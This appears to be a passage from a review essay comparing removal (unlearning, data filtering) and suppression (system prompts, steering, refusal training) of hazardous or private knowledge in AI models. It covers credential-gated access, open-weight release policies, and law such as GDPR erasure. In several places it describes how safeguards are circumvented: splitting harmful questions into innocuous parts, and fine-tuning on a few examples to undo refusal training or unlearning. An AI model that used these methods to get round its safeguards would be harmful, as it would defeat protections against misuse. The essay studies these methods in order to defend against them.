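*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes the more fundamental argument that whether a question should be answered can depend on who is asking. Its first example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, and so might someone trying to alter a virus to escape immunity. Both would type the same words, so a filter that reads only the text can't tell them apart, and unlearning the answer would deny it to both. Anyone can claim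 in the chat to be a virologist. Refusing only plainly harmful requests doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can split a harmful question into several ordinary-looking ones.

Wybitul proposes refusing such borderline requests by default and answering them only for users who have verified their identity or credentials. An identity check, which costs under two dollars per user, might be enough for gene-editing protocols, while questions about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. Legitimate users lose nothing if the operator asks for verification only where the system would otherwise refuse, but restricting questions that the system now answers would inconvenience some of them. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. The scheme would also link real names to sensitive questions, and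 it could shut out researchers in countries that don't issue the certificates.

This is an argument against deleting knowledge for everyone, but it doesn't necessarily justify leaving the knowledge in a model that everyone uses. Two of Wybitul's three proposed designs depend on removal. One gives unverified users a separate model that lacks the restricted knowledge. Another unlearns the knowledge from the main model and confines it to small expert modules, and an external program checks the user's credentials whenever a module switches on. An attacker who kept the module off would avoid the check but also lose the knowledge. Wybitul describes the module design as entirely theoretical. The third design, a classifier that checks the model's outputs, uses existing technology.

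Run-time controls already allow a crude form of selective access. The operator can remove a system prompt or steering vector for verified accounts and keep it for everyone else, using the same weights for both.

### The case for removal

All of this assumes the operator keeps control of the weights. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them after the developer publishes them, can run the model without the system prompt, the steering or the credential check. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model never hold the weights, but their training changes them.

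Data protection law is a separate reason for removal. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers often take this right to cover trained models as well as datasets, although Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still disputed. If someone objects that a company trained on their data without consent, keeping the data out of the model's replies may not address the objection.

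Other legal duties concern only what people can find. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google should hide certain links from searches on a person's name in EU countries, but didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying data. The measures had to prevent users from reaching the links that way, or at least "seriously discourage" them. A good suppression method could meet a similar standard.

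*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) describes privacy as the most promising use of unlearning, because the target is a specific piece of data rather than a broad capability. Even then, existing tests can show only that the data is probably gone, while legally, the data is either deleted or not.

### Why neither can replace the other

Suppressing an output is not a substitute for removing the data behind it, because information left in the weights could affect other outputs or reappear under an unusual prompt.

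Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either, as the Spiderman example showed. Bogen and colleagues describe a real case in which developers trained the image model CommonCanvas only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contained no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse. But the data included personal photographs in which he appeared, and the model can still draw something very like him. To prevent this by filtering, a developer would have to find all such photographs and perhaps also exclude other cartoon mice, which copyright law lets anyone draw.

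Privacy has the same problem. Suppose a company retrains a model without one person's records. A user who enters that person's address and other details might still get a correct guess about the person's health, because the model has learned from the records of similar people. In safety, Barez, Fu and colleagues warn that a model may reconstruct an unlearned chemical synthesis from the harmless chemistry it retains.

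Suppression can require the operator to keep the unwanted information, as negative guidance does. An output filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him, so a developer could remove him from the image model and still have information about him in the deployed system. A company with a legal duty to delete data may therefore be unable to use some suppression methods.

Bogen and colleagues think that output suppression is often what people really want, and that courts and regulators should expect reasonable efforts instead of perfect results. This seems sensible for copyright, where a single failure usually does limited harm, but less reassuring for weapons knowledge, where a single failure could be enough to cause serious harm.

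### What an operator can promise

The table compares the controls under three kinds of access. The last row shows what filtering the training data offers instead.

| Control | Hosted, text access only | Hosted, with fine-tuning | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Stays on, but other text can outweigh it | Stays on, but training may make the model follow it less | Anyone can delete it |
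| Negative guidance, steering or attention edits | Stay on, but some inputs may get through | Stay on, but may suit the new weights badly | Anyone can delete them |
| Suppression trained into the weights | Users can't detach it, but some inputs may get through | A customer's training can undo it, even by accident | A little training can often undo it |
| Harmful material filtered out before training | The model knows little about the topic, but can use what a prompt contains | A customer would have to supply the material and train at length | The same applies to anyone with the weights |

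When users have only text access, an operator can promise that they can't switch the control off, but not that no wording will elicit the capability. It can fix failures as they are discovered, and because every attempt passes through its machines, it can also look for repeated attacks and close the accounts responsible.

Removal leaves a gap here that suppression can help fill. Models trained on filtered data can still use harmful information supplied in a prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking offered a complementary defence. The gap would matter more if the service let the model search the web, because the model could then look up what it had never learned.

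*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes changes to a model's weights as a threat only for open-weight models, but hosted fine-tuning is an exception. Thinking Machines, which sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, places hosted fine-tuning between text access and downloadable weights in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company says fine-tuning permits more misuse than text access, but the provider can still monitor customers, maintain guardrails and revoke access.

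Keeping a guardrail switched on is not enough when customers can train the model. An operator fits a steering vector to one set of weights, and a customer's training may change the activations the vector acts on, so the operator would need to retest its controls on each customer's model. A separate filter on the finished output is easier to rely on, because the customer's training doesn't change the filter.

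Run-time controls are still somewhat useful when the weights are public. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that external safeguards are trivial to disable but can still prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated users and give other developers something to build on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But the developer can't recall the weights when someone discovers a new attack, so any protection has to withstand future attacks as well as current ones.

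### What developers and public bodies accept for open weights

Recent statements express little confidence in refusal training once a model's weights are public. The UK AI Security Institute says that training on a few dozen examples can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning within minutes. It prioritizes training-data filtering and audits in which testers have full access to the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for research on filtering and tamper-resistant unlearning, but adds that nobody yet understands which capabilities filtering works for.

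According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists refusal training among the measures developers must consider, along with phased access that begins with registered users.

Developers of open-weight models have tended to assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and to ask how much harm the model could then do. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model. Thinking Machines fine-tuned its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, because "refusal behavior cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open release. It published the weights after finding that these versions were no more dangerous than existing open models.

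The Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted a similar comparison in December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). For each area of risk, DeepSeek may publish a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open model, but one that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. For a model at the global frontier, DeepSeek must document a sufficient margin of safety. It tests candidates without the safeguards of its hosted service, which exposes any capabilities those safeguards were hiding. Finding a capability suppressed in the weights would also require adversarial fine-tuning.

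A drawback of comparing a new model with existing ones is that every release raises the baseline. A model that is too dangerous to publish today could become acceptable as soon as a rival publishes an equally dangerous one. Each such release might add little risk by itself, but a series of them could add a great deal.

DeepSeek's policy also allows it to respond to unacceptable risk by removing dangerous capabilities, according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Current methods may not be able to do this. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, used harmless stand-ins, such as geography facts and the programming language Perl, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They could cut Perl performance by about half by editing a single layer, with little damage to other programming languages, but training on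 eight examples then restored at least half of what the model had lost. Editing more layers rarely achieved the same reduction without damaging other skills or making the model cut its replies short. They concluded that unlearning after training can't yet justify an open release on its own.

### Is removal only suppression that costs more to undo?

With enough data and computing, anyone can teach a model a capability that its developer removed. One could therefore argue that removal is only an expensive form of suppression. Proud and Fram accept the premise, and aim to make recovery as costly as possible while sparing useful skills. Leaving out some details of testing, their requirement is

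loss of other abilities ≤ ε, and max M(a(θ)) ≤ τ over all attacks a in A(B)

Here A(B) is the set of attacks that someone with budget B can carry out, and M(a(θ)) is the model's score on the unwanted task after attack a. The developer will tolerate collateral damage up to ε and recovery up to τ. The formula doesn't distinguish removal from suppression, because a method passes if no attack in A(B) raises the score above τ.

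The objection is largely right, since the definition of removal already depends on how much effort recovery takes. But effort alone doesn't show whether the recovered knowledge was still in the model or came from the attacker. Ordinary Wikipedia text brought back hazardous biology knowledge in circuit-broken models, and photographs of a dog brought back guns in image models from which guns had been erased. To restore a capability that has been removed, an attacker has to find the missing material and supply it. This is a serious obstacle if the material is an unpublished laboratory protocol, but a minor one if it is in standard textbooks.

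A new attack could suddenly make knowledge that is still in the weights easy to recover, but knowledge that has been removed becomes easier to recover only if teaching the material to a model becomes easier. Making recovery harder than teaching another model the same material has little benefit, because an attacker would use the other model.

Estimates of how much effort it takes to recover a capability can also be badly wrong. Proud and Fram retrained a model on eight Perl examples at a very low learning rate, then tested it in bf16, a less precise number format that developers commonly use for released weights. About 82% of the recovered performance disappeared, apparently because rounding erased many of the small changes. At learning rates at least ten times higher, almost all of the recovery survived. A tester who tried only the lowest rate would have greatly overestimated the defence.

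Once one person restores a capability in a public model, they can publish the result for others to use. A developer should therefore set B by the best-equipped person likely to try, not by the typical user. If an estimate at that level is reliable, suppression that is hard enough to undo may prevent misuse as well as removal does. But it would not satisfy a duty to delete data, such as medical records that a company used for training without consent, because suppression only makes the records harder to extract.
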